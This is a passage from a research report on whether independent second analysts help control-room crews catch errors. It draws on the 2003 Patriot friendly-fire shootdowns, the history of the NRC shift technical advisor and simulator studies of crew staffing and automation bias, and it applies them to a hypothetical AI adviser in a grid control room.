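The reason for the rule is specific to TCAS. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate their advisories, so a crew that disobeys may fly into the path of a crew that obeys. The controller in Zurich could not see the advisories because the link that would have sent them to the ground was not yet in use. In the grid example, by contrast, the AI adviser works from an out-of-date breaker record, and a standing rule to follow it would make operators act on its error. A control room needs to decide in advance whose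 advice prevails, but Überlingen doesn't show that it should be the machine's.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

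The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March (UTC). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the aircraft descended, the battery's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, said that the operators were newly trained and that the unit had hit an Iraqi missile the day before.

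The British inquiry concluded that the classification criteria were too broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known Iraqi threat. The crew's training had also focused on reacting quickly and trusting the system, with little on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

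A second analyst at the same console would have seen the same symbol and the same lack of a reply. The analyst would have needed different information, such as the battalion's picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. The inquiry thought a wider picture would probably have helped them. Still, somebody would have had to consult it and get an answer through that relay within a minute, while the crew believed a missile was about to hit them.

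Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for decades and helped investigate the shootdowns, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Later, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. But a ready launcher in automatic mode fires, so the order that began the second look also removed the last barrier to a launch. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 that was where the false track had placed the missile, and the pilot died.

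The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. That amounts to a second opinion with a veto. Hawley objects that there is often too little time to get approval when the target is a ballistic missile. No more Iraqi missiles arrived for the units to engage, so the effect of the delay was never tested during the campaign.

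The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system was poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war because it was built for heavy missile attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very small chance of misclassifying an aircraft could lead to a shootdown. The board recommended giving operators more control over major system actions.

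Hawley doubts that this is enough. He thinks people are poor at supervising a nearly autonomous system, and that a crew without adequate training effectively leaves it fully automatic. The Army has since added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question a classification, but it has not lengthened the training much. Hawley warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he has a stake in this reading of events, although the British inquiry reached similar conclusions about trust and training.

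### Which remedy fits which failure

The staff at Three Mile Island lacked a fresh view for most of two hours. A rule for settling disagreements would not have helped them, because nobody was arguing that the valve was open. In Zurich, there was no second qualified person. The Tupolev had five people in the cockpit and one of them was right, so another adviser would have added little without a rule that told the captain whom to follow.

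The time available also limits which remedies are possible. At Three Mile Island, staff had time to call in an engineer from home. In the five minutes before the Überlingen collision, a colleague at the next desk could have helped, but not one asleep in a lounge. In the final 36 seconds, the crew had no time to weigh the evidence and could only have applied a rule they already knew.

### What accident reports cannot show

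Investigators know the outcome, which makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was. In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and believes that the launch crew didn't know they were engaging an F-18. Hindsight bias can also affect any claim that a second analyst would have prevented an accident. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and an analyst arriving then would not have known that one valve mattered most.

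Disasters are also a selected sample, which leaves out similar events that ended safely. One such event, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977, began almost identically to Three Mile Island, eighteen months earlier. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes how a relief valve stuck open there too, but the crew worked out the problem after about 20 minutes and closed the line. The reactor had been running at low power, which made the event more forgiving, so the two cases are not a fair test of the crews. The sample also leaves out the nights when one controller in Zurich worked alone and nothing happened, and without those nights nobody can calculate how much the practice raised the risk.

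Accident files also give no count of the second opinions that were wrong or wasted time. In the earlier calculation, investigators would look into the wrong actions, but most of the analyst's 490 false objections would leave no record. Überlingen did involve a harmful second opinion, when the controller repeated an order that contradicted a correct automatic advisory and the crew followed the controller.

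## The nuclear industry's required adviser on shift, 1979 to 2026

At Three Mile Island, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected what the crew on duty had missed. Afterwards the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, required a shift technical advisor so that every crew would have someone with a fresh view already in the plant. The requirement is more than four decades old, and no other mandatory, separately qualified second analyst has a longer record.

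The engineers in this post compared their own reading of the plant with a human crew's, not with an AI's recommendation, so their history has little bearing on automation bias. It is useful because it covers many ordinary shifts and can show how an organisation treats a checker it hardly ever needs, which an experiment lasting a few hours cannot.

### The post as the NRC designed it

The idea came from a group of NRC staff who reviewed the accident and published short-term recommendations in July 1979. According to a later NRC account, they wanted someone with a bachelor's degree or equivalent in engineering or science, who knew the plant and its control room and had special training in analysing accidents there. The engineer's main job was to assess abnormal events and advise the control room staff. The engineer advised the shift supervisor, who kept the authority to decide. Plants had to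 fill the post from January 1980.

The NRC also wanted the engineer to be independent of the operations staff. This addressed two ways independence can fail, shared reasoning and a shared chain of command. It did less about shared information, because the engineer was in the same control room as the crew and read largely the same instruments.

The NRC meant the shift technical advisor to be an interim measure. Its 1980 action plan, NUREG-0737, let plants drop the post once they had raised the qualifications of their supervisors and senior operators and improved their control rooms. In a longer-term review of staffing, the NRC listed as an open question whether to require the post at all.

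The shift technical advisor could be a temporary post if its purpose was to supply engineering knowledge that crews lacked, because better-educated supervisors would make it redundant. But a crew that has settled on a wrong diagnosis may need someone who had no part in it, and giving supervisors degrees would not meet that need.

### How rarely crews needed the adviser

Shift technical advisors seldom had a serious event to assess. The NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) examined 17 events from a two-and-a-half-year period and estimated that these were a quarter to a third of the events that had significantly challenged operating crews in that time. That implies 51 to 68 such events in all, or 20 to 27 a year. With about 111 operating reactor units in the country, a unit would have had one every four to five and a half years. If five engineers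 took turns in the post, each would have faced one every 20 to 27 years.

The rate may well have been higher when the post was new, but a crew could still work for years without seeing its engineer help in an emergency. That gave crews little reason to trust the engineer, and an adviser helps little if nobody listens. In the earlier calculation for a grid control room, an independent analyst stopped 42 of the 60 wrong recommendations that the operator had missed. If the supervisor ignores half of the analyst's correct objections, the number falls to 21. An analyst whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the operator's also stops 21. By this measure, an independent engineer is no more useful than one whose misses have that correlation with the crew's if the crew listens to the independent engineer only half as often.

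### The argument over the dual role

One way to get crews to listen to the adviser was to give the job to a crew member. In 1983 the NRC staff proposed a rule to put engineering expertise among the licensed senior operators, who direct the work at the controls. The staff expected better diagnosis on shift, more exchange between each company's operations and engineering departments, and a more professional operating staff. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the agency on reactor safety, supported the proposal while observing that it moved away from a shift technical advisor independent of operations.

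The following year the staff turned the idea into a draft policy that let a plant either keep a separate shift technical advisor or combine the job with a senior operator's in a dual role. ACRS (1984) again backed giving plants the choice. Its members hoped that higher qualifications would bring better pay and status and so attract better people to control rooms. They also wanted the change to be gradual, because plants could lose operating experience if it were sudden.

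Three members added comments. Harold Lewis thought the committee should say openly that it preferred to merge the two functions. Jesse Ebersole opposed merging them. He suspected that the idea came largely from the inexperience of the engineers then in the post, some of whom met the requirements on paper but could do more harm than good in a control room. He wanted to find better engineers instead, because he thought a senior operator in a dual role would lose the outside view, even with engineering training. He pointed to the Air Florida jet that hit a Washington bridge after take-off in 1982, and thought it "rather clear" that a third party's perspective in the cockpit would have prevented the crash.

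The staff looked into this and replied within weeks. According to NRC (1984), the official who had led the crash investigation told them by telephone that a third crew member would not have prevented the accident. A presidential task force had also concluded in 1981 that safety did not justify adding a third person to the cockpits of new jets. Airlines had flown jets with two-person crews since the mid-1960s, and accidents had declined over that period.

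Neither side had strong evidence. Accidents declined while many other things in aviation were changing, so the decline is weak evidence about crew size, and Ebersole admitted that the accident report did not discuss a third person's perspective. The crash also does not clearly support either side. The first officer questioned the engine readings during the take-off run, but the captain carried on. A third crew member might have persuaded him to stop, or he might have overruled that person too, as the Tupolev's captain did over Überlingen.

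The staff agreed with Ebersole's main point, that a person in a dual role would find it harder to keep a "diverse" perspective, but argued that other advantages made up for it. The same person would have both engineering knowledge and operating experience, and the crew would accept that person more readily.

David Ward, the committee's acting chairman, wanted to go further and eventually abolish the post. He would have required shift supervisors to hold engineering degrees, so that one person had both the analytical ability and the authority. Ward thought a separate engineer would be a "back-seat driver" in an emergency, and that an on-site engineering group, always on call, could give crews deeper support than any one person could.

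The Commissioners who head the NRC approved the policy in September 1985. The NRC sent it to the plants the following February and asked for their plans. Anyone in a dual role needed a senior operator's licence and either a bachelor's degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science or a professional engineer's licence. Plants that kept a separate shift technical advisor had to meet the 1980 criteria, and the policy encouraged them to involve that person in normal shift work. The Commissioners preferred the dual role because the expertise would come from people who knew the plant thoroughly and whom crews would believe.

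### What plants did with the choice

In May 1991 the NRC staff surveyed what plants had done. They reported the results to the Commissioners in January 1992, in a paper later attached to an NRC letter about a single plant, Partlow's *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader* (1992). Most plants had not followed the Commission's preference. Separate shift technical advisors served 79 units, and 32 units relied on the dual role alone. Some companies had never made the changes they had told the NRC they would make.

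The separate engineers often took little part in the shift, and at 15 plants their responsibilities did not include significant involvement in it. The staff particularly wanted them to read the plant logs and attend the handover between crews, so that they would know which equipment was out of service and how the crew had lined up the valves. In the grid example, a second analyst who never read the maintenance crew's log would start with the same mistaken view of the grid as the AI adviser.

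At 20 of the 79 units, the engineer was only on call and spent much of the time outside the control room. Some engineers had sleeping quarters in the plant and were on call for 24 hours. They generally had to reach the control room within ten minutes of the start of an abnormal event. The NRC staff had earlier accepted this arrangement because they believed an on-call engineer could still provide the necessary expertise. By 1992 they thought it did not appear to meet the intent of the policy. At several plants, the operating licence conditions described the post as on-shift although the engineer was on call, and the staff raised this with each company.

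Many plants also trained their shift technical advisors separately from the crews they would advise. The staff wanted the advisors in the simulator with their own crews, including during the crews' requalification exams. This need not conflict with the earlier finding that checkers with the same training tend to miss the same errors, because a crew and its engineer can practise speaking up, listening and settling disagreements together while the engineer still learns to diagnose faults separately. At several plants with separate engineers, staff appeared to lack confidence in them.

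Plants also differed on whom the engineer should report to. Some placed the shift technical advisor outside operations management, which the NRC staff thought might allow a more objective view. But the staff warned that plants had to weigh a separate reporting line against the need for the crew to accept the engineer. A control room that hires a second analyst for an AI adviser faces the same choice. An analyst who reports to the manager who bought the AI may suffer for objecting, but operators may pay little attention to one from a distant safety department.

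### The dual role in real events

Opponents of the dual role feared that a senior operator who doubled as shift technical advisor would become just another operator in an emergency. The 17 events of the early 1990s allowed a partial test of this. They included a relief valve that stuck open, a ruptured pipe in a turbine building and a loss of cooling during shutdown. After each event, a team from the NRC office that analyses operating experience went to the plant, usually for one to three days, to interview staff and collect records.

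The investigators concluded in their 1992 draft that the dual role had impaired crews. When one senior operator took on the advisory function, the others became overloaded. A plant that filled both required posts with one person, as the policy allowed, had one person fewer on shift than a plant with a separate engineer. According to the staff's January 1992 paper, this left few people to direct the crew, read out the procedures and work the controls. Some crews also gave the person in the dual role extra tasks, such as notifying the authorities.

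The investigators also found that people in the dual role sometimes lacked "fresh eyes" because they had been involved in the shift's work. The objection was therefore right but incomplete. A senior operator in the dual role could either keep working with the crew and lose the outside view, or step back and leave the crew short of a senior operator.

The same investigators reported errors that an outside view might catch. Past experience, training or instructions from management had led some operators to disbelieve correct readings or take the wrong action. In two events within four months, operators overrode automatic safety systems that the plant needed. Operators were slow to recognise some events because they had trouble applying their knowledge to unusual conditions.

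The NRC studied events in which human performance had played a strong part. It did not set out to compare the two arrangements, so the events are limited evidence for such a comparison. The investigators' main conclusions do not include a count of crews with a dual role or a comparison with other crews' performance. The survey had shown that separate engineers had problems too. The mechanism is still plausible, because one person cannot direct a crew through an emergency procedure and also stand back from it.

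The same conflict would arise if a control room asked one of its licensed operators to check an AI adviser. The operator could do this on a quiet afternoon, but in the grid emergency, the operator at the switching desk has to prepare the breaker command in the same minutes that the check is useful.

### Fire brigades and telephones

A separate engineer's role is designed to avoid this conflict, but plants found other uses for an engineer who had no controls to work. An NRC staff memo on fire brigades explains why they were tempted. It assumed a minimum crew of six at a single-unit plant: a shift supervisor, two reactor operators, two auxiliary operators who worked elsewhere in the plant, and the shift technical advisor. The supervisor had to stay in overall charge, one reactor operator had to stay at the controls, and the memo argued that the engineer had to remain available to the control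 room. That left three people for a fire brigade that could need five.

Two events in 1991 brought the shortage to the NRC's attention. In April, a hydrogen fire broke out in a generator at the Maine Yankee plant. Operators from another shift happened to be available, but the control room staff still had a heavy workload because they had to supply people for the fire brigade while responding to the event. The workload contributed to their failure to notify some key emergency staff. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-77* (1991) does not mention the shift technical advisor in its account of the fire, so the event is evidence of thin staffing but not of what happened to the adviser's role.

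The second event, at the Yankee-Rowe plant in Massachusetts that June, does involve the shift technical advisor. At 11:50 p.m., lightning struck the switchyard, started a fire, and cut off outside power and the normal telephones. The reactor shut down. Two of the five fire brigade members stayed away from the fire because the crew needed them to start an emergency pump. Once the plant was initially stable, the shift supervisor sent the shift technical advisor to the central alarm station to telephone the plant manager on a line that worked without power. The crew notified Vermont and Massachusetts late, which the NRC attributed partly to the lack of staff.

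The supervisor's decision was reasonable, and the notice does not link any wrong diagnosis to the engineer's absence. But it shows how easily a second analyst can end up as a messenger in an emergency. Everyone else had a task that could not wait, and no one could see the benefit of an independent assessment at the time.

At Vermont Yankee, the company's plan included such a reassignment. If an event involved a fire, the shift technical advisor would lead the fire brigade instead of assessing the accident. The company argued that this made the best use of the engineer's knowledge. After a year and a half of meetings and letters, Partlow replied for the NRC that the two duties were incompatible, because a fire could cause the kind of event the engineer was supposed to assess. But he took no action, because the agency was reviewing its whole policy on the post. He said only that it might ask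 the company to change the practice later.

The NRC sent the industry further warnings in 1993. *Information Notice No. 93-44* (1993) described an event that affected both reactors at one site, where unusual staffing had hampered the response. It reported that the company then changed its rules so that each operating reactor would always have two reactor operators. That October, Information Notice 93-81 dealt with the shift technical advisor directly, warning companies about engineers who were distracted from assessing an accident because they were also serving as fire brigade leader or handling communications. Such notices inform companies of a problem but do not require them to do anything.

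### Why the NRC left the rules alone

The NRC's *Issue 175*, the agency's record of how it resolved the staffing question, reports that an industry body surveyed 113 plant operators and received 110 replies. 93% had reviewed their staffing after the 1991 notice, and the others had done so recently. Some added staff, spread the work more evenly or modified equipment so that operators had less to do. All concluded that their existing staffing would have been adequate for the two events in the notice. However, they were judging their own arrangements, and extra staff would have cost them money.

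The NRC also sent researchers from a national laboratory to seven plants, where crews talked and walked through accident scenarios that would strain a small staff. None of the companies had used a systematic method to decide how many people they needed, although such methods existed. Plants with reactors from the same or similar vendors made very different decisions in the same scenarios. All seven typically had more people on shift than the minimum, but that could change because they were trying to cut operating costs.

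The NRC published the results in 1995 and closed the issue the following year without new requirements, so it did not turn its finding on fire brigade duty into a general prohibition as part of this review. Staff believed they did not have enough evidence to justify a rule for all plants and chose to deal with problems plant by plant.

A rule was hard to justify because serious events were rare. If each unit has one such event every four or five years, and the shift technical advisor makes a difference in only some of them, it may take decades to collect enough cases to show the benefit, while the post costs money every year. An operator of an AI adviser would have the same trouble justifying a second analyst who has caught nothing for years, unless it tests the analyst with planted errors.

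### New reactors without the post

Companies that design new reactors have since questioned whether they need the post. NuScale won the NRC's approval for a staffing plan that lets three licensed operators run up to 12 small reactors from one control room without a shift technical advisor. The justification is that the reactors can shut down and cool themselves without operator action or outside power, so a crew has far fewer urgent decisions to make and a wrong diagnosis does less damage.

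In March 2026 the NRC made a similar change available to new reactors more generally by issuing Part 53, a set of licensing rules that replaces the shift technical advisor with a requirement to have engineering expertise available to the crew. In its 2024 draft, the agency envisaged an engineer who could help within ten minutes, possibly from off site, and would advise the crew but not direct it.

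This is close to what Ward proposed in 1984, except that Ward wanted the engineering group on site. It also resembles the on-call arrangement that the NRC staff criticised in 1992, including the ten minutes. The staff worried that engineers who spent their time elsewhere would not know the state of the plant when called. A remote engineer who followed the plant's data all day could avoid some of this problem, but one who joined only when called could not. The crew also has to realise that it needs help, and the crew at Three Mile Island trusted a wrong diagnosis for more than two hours.

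The 2024 draft's ten-minute limit for the second analyst to arrive may be short enough for a reactor that can cool itself for hours. In the grid emergency, the supervisor loses one remedy after four minutes and the line after ten, so an analyst who met that limit could still arrive too late to prevent either loss.

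## Simulator experiments with control crews

A nuclear plant may run for years without an emergency that would show whether a shift technical advisor helps. In a training simulator, which is a copy of the control room connected to a computer model of the plant, researchers can put a crew through four emergencies in a session and then repeat them with different people. Most of the experiments below used licensed operators, and several varied who was in the crew.

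A person added to a crew may have information that the others lack. They may instead have the same information but a separate task, such as watching for changes while the others act, or the same information and a share of the same work. Most of these experiments added someone who saw what the crew saw, so they mainly test whether a separate task is enough without extra information.

### Crews with and without a shift technical advisor

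*Simulator experiments* (1984) summarises the most direct test, a 1983 experiment on a boiling water reactor simulator. Sixteen crews took part, each with a senior operator in charge of a reactor operator, and half the crews also had a shift technical advisor. The researchers split the crews again by how long the senior operator had held that post, either 1 to 17 months or 25 to 114 months. Every crew faced four simulated emergencies.

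The researchers compared each crew's actions with the correct procedure. For every task, they scored whether the crew started it, how many steps the crew got right, whether it stayed within operating limits and met the success criteria, and how long it took. The advisor made no significant difference to overall team performance. The senior operator's experience also made little difference, except that crews led by less experienced senior operators tended to finish tasks faster.

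The advisor may have been useless, but this experiment would probably have missed a moderate benefit. A simple comparison of eight crews with eight others has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one and a half standard deviations, which means the average crew with an advisor does better than about 93% of the crews without one. There was also little room for improvement. Operators in earlier experiments in the same research programme left out about 5% of the required actions, so an advisor who prevented half of these omissions would raise a crew's score only from 95% to 97.5%.

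The scoring also missed much of what an advisor does. Krois and Haas (1985) explain in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* that the researchers had to mark many monitoring tasks as "not observable" because observers could not tell whether an operator had glanced at a gauge. An advisor's doubt about a diagnosis would affect the score only if it changed what the operators did or how quickly they did it.

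A second experiment, at a simulator for a pressurized water reactor, fixed some of these problems. Half of its 20 three-person crews had a shift technical advisor as a fourth member. The experiment added measures of how well the whole crew controlled the plant, such as how long the cooling water stayed too close to boiling. The company's instructors wrote one scenario to involve the advisor, combining a broken steam line with the loss of a water storage tank. Senior operators with an advisor reported a significantly lower mental workload than those without one, which had not happened in the first experiment. Krois and Haas do not report that crews with an advisor performed better.

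In both experiments, the advisors reported lower workloads than the operators. They therefore had attention to spare for checking, though they would also have reported lower workloads if they had little to do. The advisors had a separate task in principle, but worked in the same room and from the same instruments as everyone else.

Simulator sessions also differ from real shifts because the experiments took place during scheduled training, when operators expect something to go wrong. When the researchers compared earlier simulator results with plant records, experienced operators of boiling water reactors had reacted six to seven times faster in the simulator. Krois and Haas call these comparisons suggestive, not conclusive, and less experienced operators at another type of plant showed no such gap. Still, an outsider who notices a problem presumably helps a crew less when it is already looking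 for trouble.

The link between teamwork and speed of diagnosis also depends on the type of emergency. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) describes work at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, where observers rated how well crews thought together as a team. In textbook accidents, the ratings were unrelated to the time crews took to find the cause (a correlation of 0.01), but in complicated accidents, better-rated crews were faster (a correlation of −0.60). Crews that diagnose quickly may also look better coordinated to an observer, so teamwork may not explain the whole difference. Still, if teamwork matters mostly in complicated emergencies, an experiment based on textbook ones will tend to find that an extra person adds nothing.

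### Fixation on a first diagnosis

Crews in unusual emergencies often start with a reasonable diagnosis and keep it too long. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook call this fixation, which they define as keeping an inappropriate judgement or course of action despite opportunities to revise it. By this definition, a crew that never had evidence against its diagnosis, or never learned what that evidence meant, is not fixated.

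In a fixation, the first diagnosis usually fits the little that people know at that point. They then interpret new evidence in light of that diagnosis and discount or explain away whatever does not fit, as the crew at Three Mile Island did with the hot pipe. This is especially likely in emergencies where the early signs point strongly to a wrong answer and the later, weaker ones point to the right answer. Woods and Cook call these garden path problems, and they attribute the resulting errors to a way of reasoning that usually works rather than to ignorance.

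Telling operators to keep an open mind does not solve this, because they also need to ignore the many signals in an emergency that mean nothing. An operator who follows every signal never forms a coherent picture of the plant.

An AI adviser could produce a garden path in the grid example. Its recommendation arrives at 14:01, complete and confidently worded, and is the strongest early sign the supervisor has. The evidence against it would be weaker, perhaps a neighbouring line carrying slightly more current than the database predicts. A supervisor who has accepted the recommendation can easily blame a faulty meter for the difference.

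In 1984 David Woods, who studies how people and machines handle emergencies, published an analysis of simulated nuclear accidents. Crews often noticed their own slips, such as operating the wrong control, but a wrong judgement about the state of the plant tended to last until someone else questioned it. This is probably because a slip has a visible result that the operator did not intend, whereas after a wrong diagnosis the operator does what they meant to do and can use the diagnosis to explain whatever happens next.

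*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) cites a review of several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies. When crews corrected a wrong assessment of the plant, the correction came mainly from other crew members who brought a fresh point of view. These crew members lacked the history that had made the wrong diagnosis seem obvious, though they may have had the same instruments.

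This is the best support in the simulator literature for a second analyst, but it covers only the corrections that happened. It does not show how likely a newcomer is to correct a wrong diagnosis, because it leaves out newcomers who accepted one, as the superintendent who arrived at Three Mile Island at 4:45 did. If newcomers made 10 of 12 corrections, their success rate could still be 80% or 20%, depending on how many others missed the error.

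Woods and Cook suggest several ways to make people more likely to revise their assessment of a problem. An organisation can bring in someone not influenced by the immediate situation, appoint a person or group to criticise the others' assessment, or improve the displays, since poor feedback about what the plant is doing often contributes to fixation. An independent first assessment provides the uninfluenced view. Using a critic takes less effort, but the critic checks the assessment after seeing it and may be misled in the same way.

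### Where the advisor sits

An adviser can also lose a fresh view of the situation. In a 2013 study at Halden with Swedish operators, a shift technical advisor helped in certain circumstances but did not improve the crews' general performance. Bye suggests two plausible reasons, that the advisor worked as a member of the team and that the shift supervisor delegated tasks to him. The researchers noticed that the advisor had a better overview when he watched the crew on video from another room without interacting with them.

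*An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators' Perception of Groupthink* (Kaarstad, Mc Donald and Odéen, 2024) summarises an experiment in which five crews of licensed operators who normally worked together each went through six complex scenarios. The shift technical advisor sat next to the supervisor, at a separate desk in the same room, or in a separate room. In all three positions he had plant data and could see and hear the operators.

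The advisor's position had no effect on the crews' performance. Experts who watched the sessions judged that he did his job as an independent advisor better from the separate room. The researchers also looked for groupthink, in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop assessing alternatives realistically. They saw it in all three arrangements, but most often when the advisor was in the same room as the crew.

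Five crews are too few to rule out a modest effect on performance. Kaarstad and colleagues add that groupthink affected only short parts of the scenarios, so it would hardly change a score for the whole session. The expert ratings are weaker evidence than the performance scores, because experts rating how someone gives advice can hardly avoid seeing where that person sits. But the ratings agree with earlier observations at Halden. Supervisors and advisors who sat side by side often formed a small unit apart from the rest of the crew, and operators who sat close together seemed to question each other less.

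The experiment changed the advisor's distance from the crew but not the information he received. In the separate room he still heard the crew's diagnosis as they formed it, so any check he made was primed by it. An advisor who saw only the plant data for the first few minutes would have been more independent, but the experiment did not test this.

Kaarstad and colleagues also interviewed two crews about how to avoid groupthink. The operators disagreed on whether seating matters. Some suggested that the leader should speak last or not at all, because a confident statement at the start of a discussion can stop the others from considering alternatives. An AI adviser that displays its answer a minute into an emergency may have the same effect.

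### More people and fewer people

Other experiments changed the number of operators without giving anyone the job of checking. The largest used crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. In *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000) examined whether smaller crews could run reactors that rely more on automatic and self-acting safety systems.

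Eight crews each worked through five accidents lasting 1 to 2.5 hours. Four crews used Loviisa's training simulator, which represented a conventional plant. The other four used the Halden simulator, which represented an advanced plant with more automation, computer displays and slower-developing accidents. In each setting, two crews had four members. The other two had three members each in the conventional plant and two each in the advanced plant, where the supervisor was also an operator.

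The researchers froze the simulator several times in each scenario and asked the operators about their workload and whether particular plant readings were rising, falling or steady. Trained observers rated the crews, and the researchers scored how well each crew completed the necessary tasks.

In the conventional plant, the crews of four received better ratings than the crews of three. In the advanced plant, the crews of two did slightly better than the crews of four. Large and small crews handled the critical tasks equally well, but the larger crews were better at the later work of cooling and stabilising the plant. Hallbert and colleagues think the smaller crews dropped tasks that seemed less urgent. The supervisors who doubled as operators reported much higher workloads than anyone else. They worried about keeping an overview while operating the plant, dealing with calls from outside,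 and being alone in the room when their colleague left to check something.

Each combination of plant and crew size had only two crews, so one strong crew could produce much of the apparent advantage of the two-person teams. The analysis of the observers' ratings seems to have treated about 120 ratings from eight crews as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The researchers also discussed results up to a significance level of 0.20, because they considered overlooking a real effect as serious as reporting a false one. At that level, about one in five comparisons with no real difference will look noteworthy. The main differences passed stricter thresholds, but the small number of crews limits those findings too.

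The fourth crew member was a licensed technician who carried out tasks for the supervisor and helped watch the plant's critical functions. He had no separate information and was not assigned to question the diagnosis. The study is therefore evidence about how much work a crew can do, and provides little evidence about second analysts. It does support the earlier objection to the dual role, since the person who both supervised and operated was the most overloaded crew member. Those crews still received the best ratings, but Hallbert and colleagues warn that performance can hold steady as workload rises and then drop suddenly.

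The crews' understanding of what the plant was doing fell by about 20% after the accident began and never fully recovered. An on-call analyst who joins at that point would be briefed by people whose understanding is at its lowest, so the analyst would do better to start from the measurements.

Hallbert and colleagues also review research on the drawbacks of teams. Members may rely on a colleague to do something without checking that it was done, or keep quiet about evidence that contradicts the group's view.

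### A person whose job is to watch

A more recent Halden experiment, reported in *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors* (Arigi and Eitrheim, 2024), shows what happens when a larger crew has someone free to watch. Twenty licensed operators from the United States and Sweden worked in four crews of two and four crews of three. Each crew ran six simulated small reactors from one room and could divide the work as it liked.

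In the crews of two, each person mostly took three of the six reactors. At first one person checked the other's actions, but they gave this up as the scenarios became harder. In the crews of three, one person typically acted and another checked, while the third watched all six reactors, though in some cases people combined watching with other work. When the researchers made the power of one reactor rise abnormally, all four crews of three noticed it on the large shared display within seconds. The crews of two missed it for at least a few minutes.

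Everyone could see the same display, so in this case a separate task was enough without separate information. Anyone who looked could easily recognise the rising power, which makes it similar to the easy errors in the earlier calculation. A third person would probably have helped less with a fault that the display did not show, such as the wrong breaker record in the grid example.

The comparison between the crews is not entirely fair, because the first two crews learned about the simulator in a classroom from pictures of the screens, while later crews practised on the simulator itself. The two-person crews went first, so some of them were probably less well prepared. The sample was also small, although a gap between seconds and minutes in all eight crews is unlikely to be due to chance.

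As the scenarios became more complicated, the crews talked less, and people sometimes wrongly assumed that someone else was doing a task. The role of watcher moved between people depending on who had less to do, and the watching got worse when the others called that person away to check an action. Yankee-Rowe's shift technical advisor ended up on the telephone in 1991 in much the same way. A control room that wants a second analyst to watch an AI adviser needs to forbid the supervisor from giving that person other work during an emergency.

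### Two people and one automated display

Anyone who looked could see the abnormal power in the Halden experiment, but automation can also give people a reason not to look. Some modern control rooms have computerised procedures, which show each step of an emergency procedure on a screen and automatically check whether the plant meets the required condition, displaying a green tick if it does and a red cross if it doesn't.

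Researchers working with Halden tested whether people would notice when this evaluation was wrong. Bye reports that participants at a training centre, who did not hold operator's licences, found the errors when the screen showed a red cross for a condition the plant met, but not when it showed a green tick for a condition the plant did not meet. A false cross interrupts the procedure and makes people investigate, but after a false tick they go on to the next step. Missing a false tick is an example of automation bias, and false ticks are the more dangerous of the two errors.

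A follow-up at a real plant's training simulator found no such problem, because the crew there checked everything. The plant's rules required this, and the crew had trained in it. The difference could be due to the licences, the rules or the training, and the two studies cannot separate their effects. However, checking everything adds work. Bye cites research in which crews who followed computerised procedures closely increased the shift supervisor's workload, largely through confirming each step, and asks what would happen in more complex situations.

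Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested whether a second person reduces automation bias in two flight experiments, published in 2000 and 2001. In the first, students did simulated flight tasks alone or in pairs with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid had not flagged, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted. Teaching participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unflagged problems. The later experiment, with professional pilots, also found no clear advantage for two-person crews.

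Two operators may perform no better than one because the display influences both in the same way. Suppose a green tick leads each of them to skip the underlying instrument reading 80% of the time. If they skip readings independently, at least one of them checks the reading in 36% of cases, compared with 20% for one operator alone. But if both check only when something about the step seems odd, they tend to check the same steps. If they always check the same steps, the figure is 20%, the same as for one operator. Each may also skip a reading because they believe the other has checked it, which could push the figure below 20%.

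If the control room instead assigns one of them to read the instrument at every step, whatever the screen shows, the pair always checks it. That person doesn't need more expertise or access to anything new. The plant whose crew checked everything had made this a rule, so the tick no longer affected whether people looked.

An AI adviser is harder to check in this way than a computerised procedure. The crew can check each tick in a procedure against a single reading. A recommendation to open a breaker depends on many measurements and on a model of the whole grid, so the rule would have to specify which facts the second analyst confirms, from which source, and in what order. In the grid example, the analyst would need to confirm the state of the breakers rather than the line loads on the supervisor's screen.

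## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

In most experiments on AI advice, an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. The person can go wrong by accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice.

A second analyst can make the same errors, and which error is more common may depend on whether the analyst judges the situation before or after seeing the AI's output.

### Combining judgements afterwards

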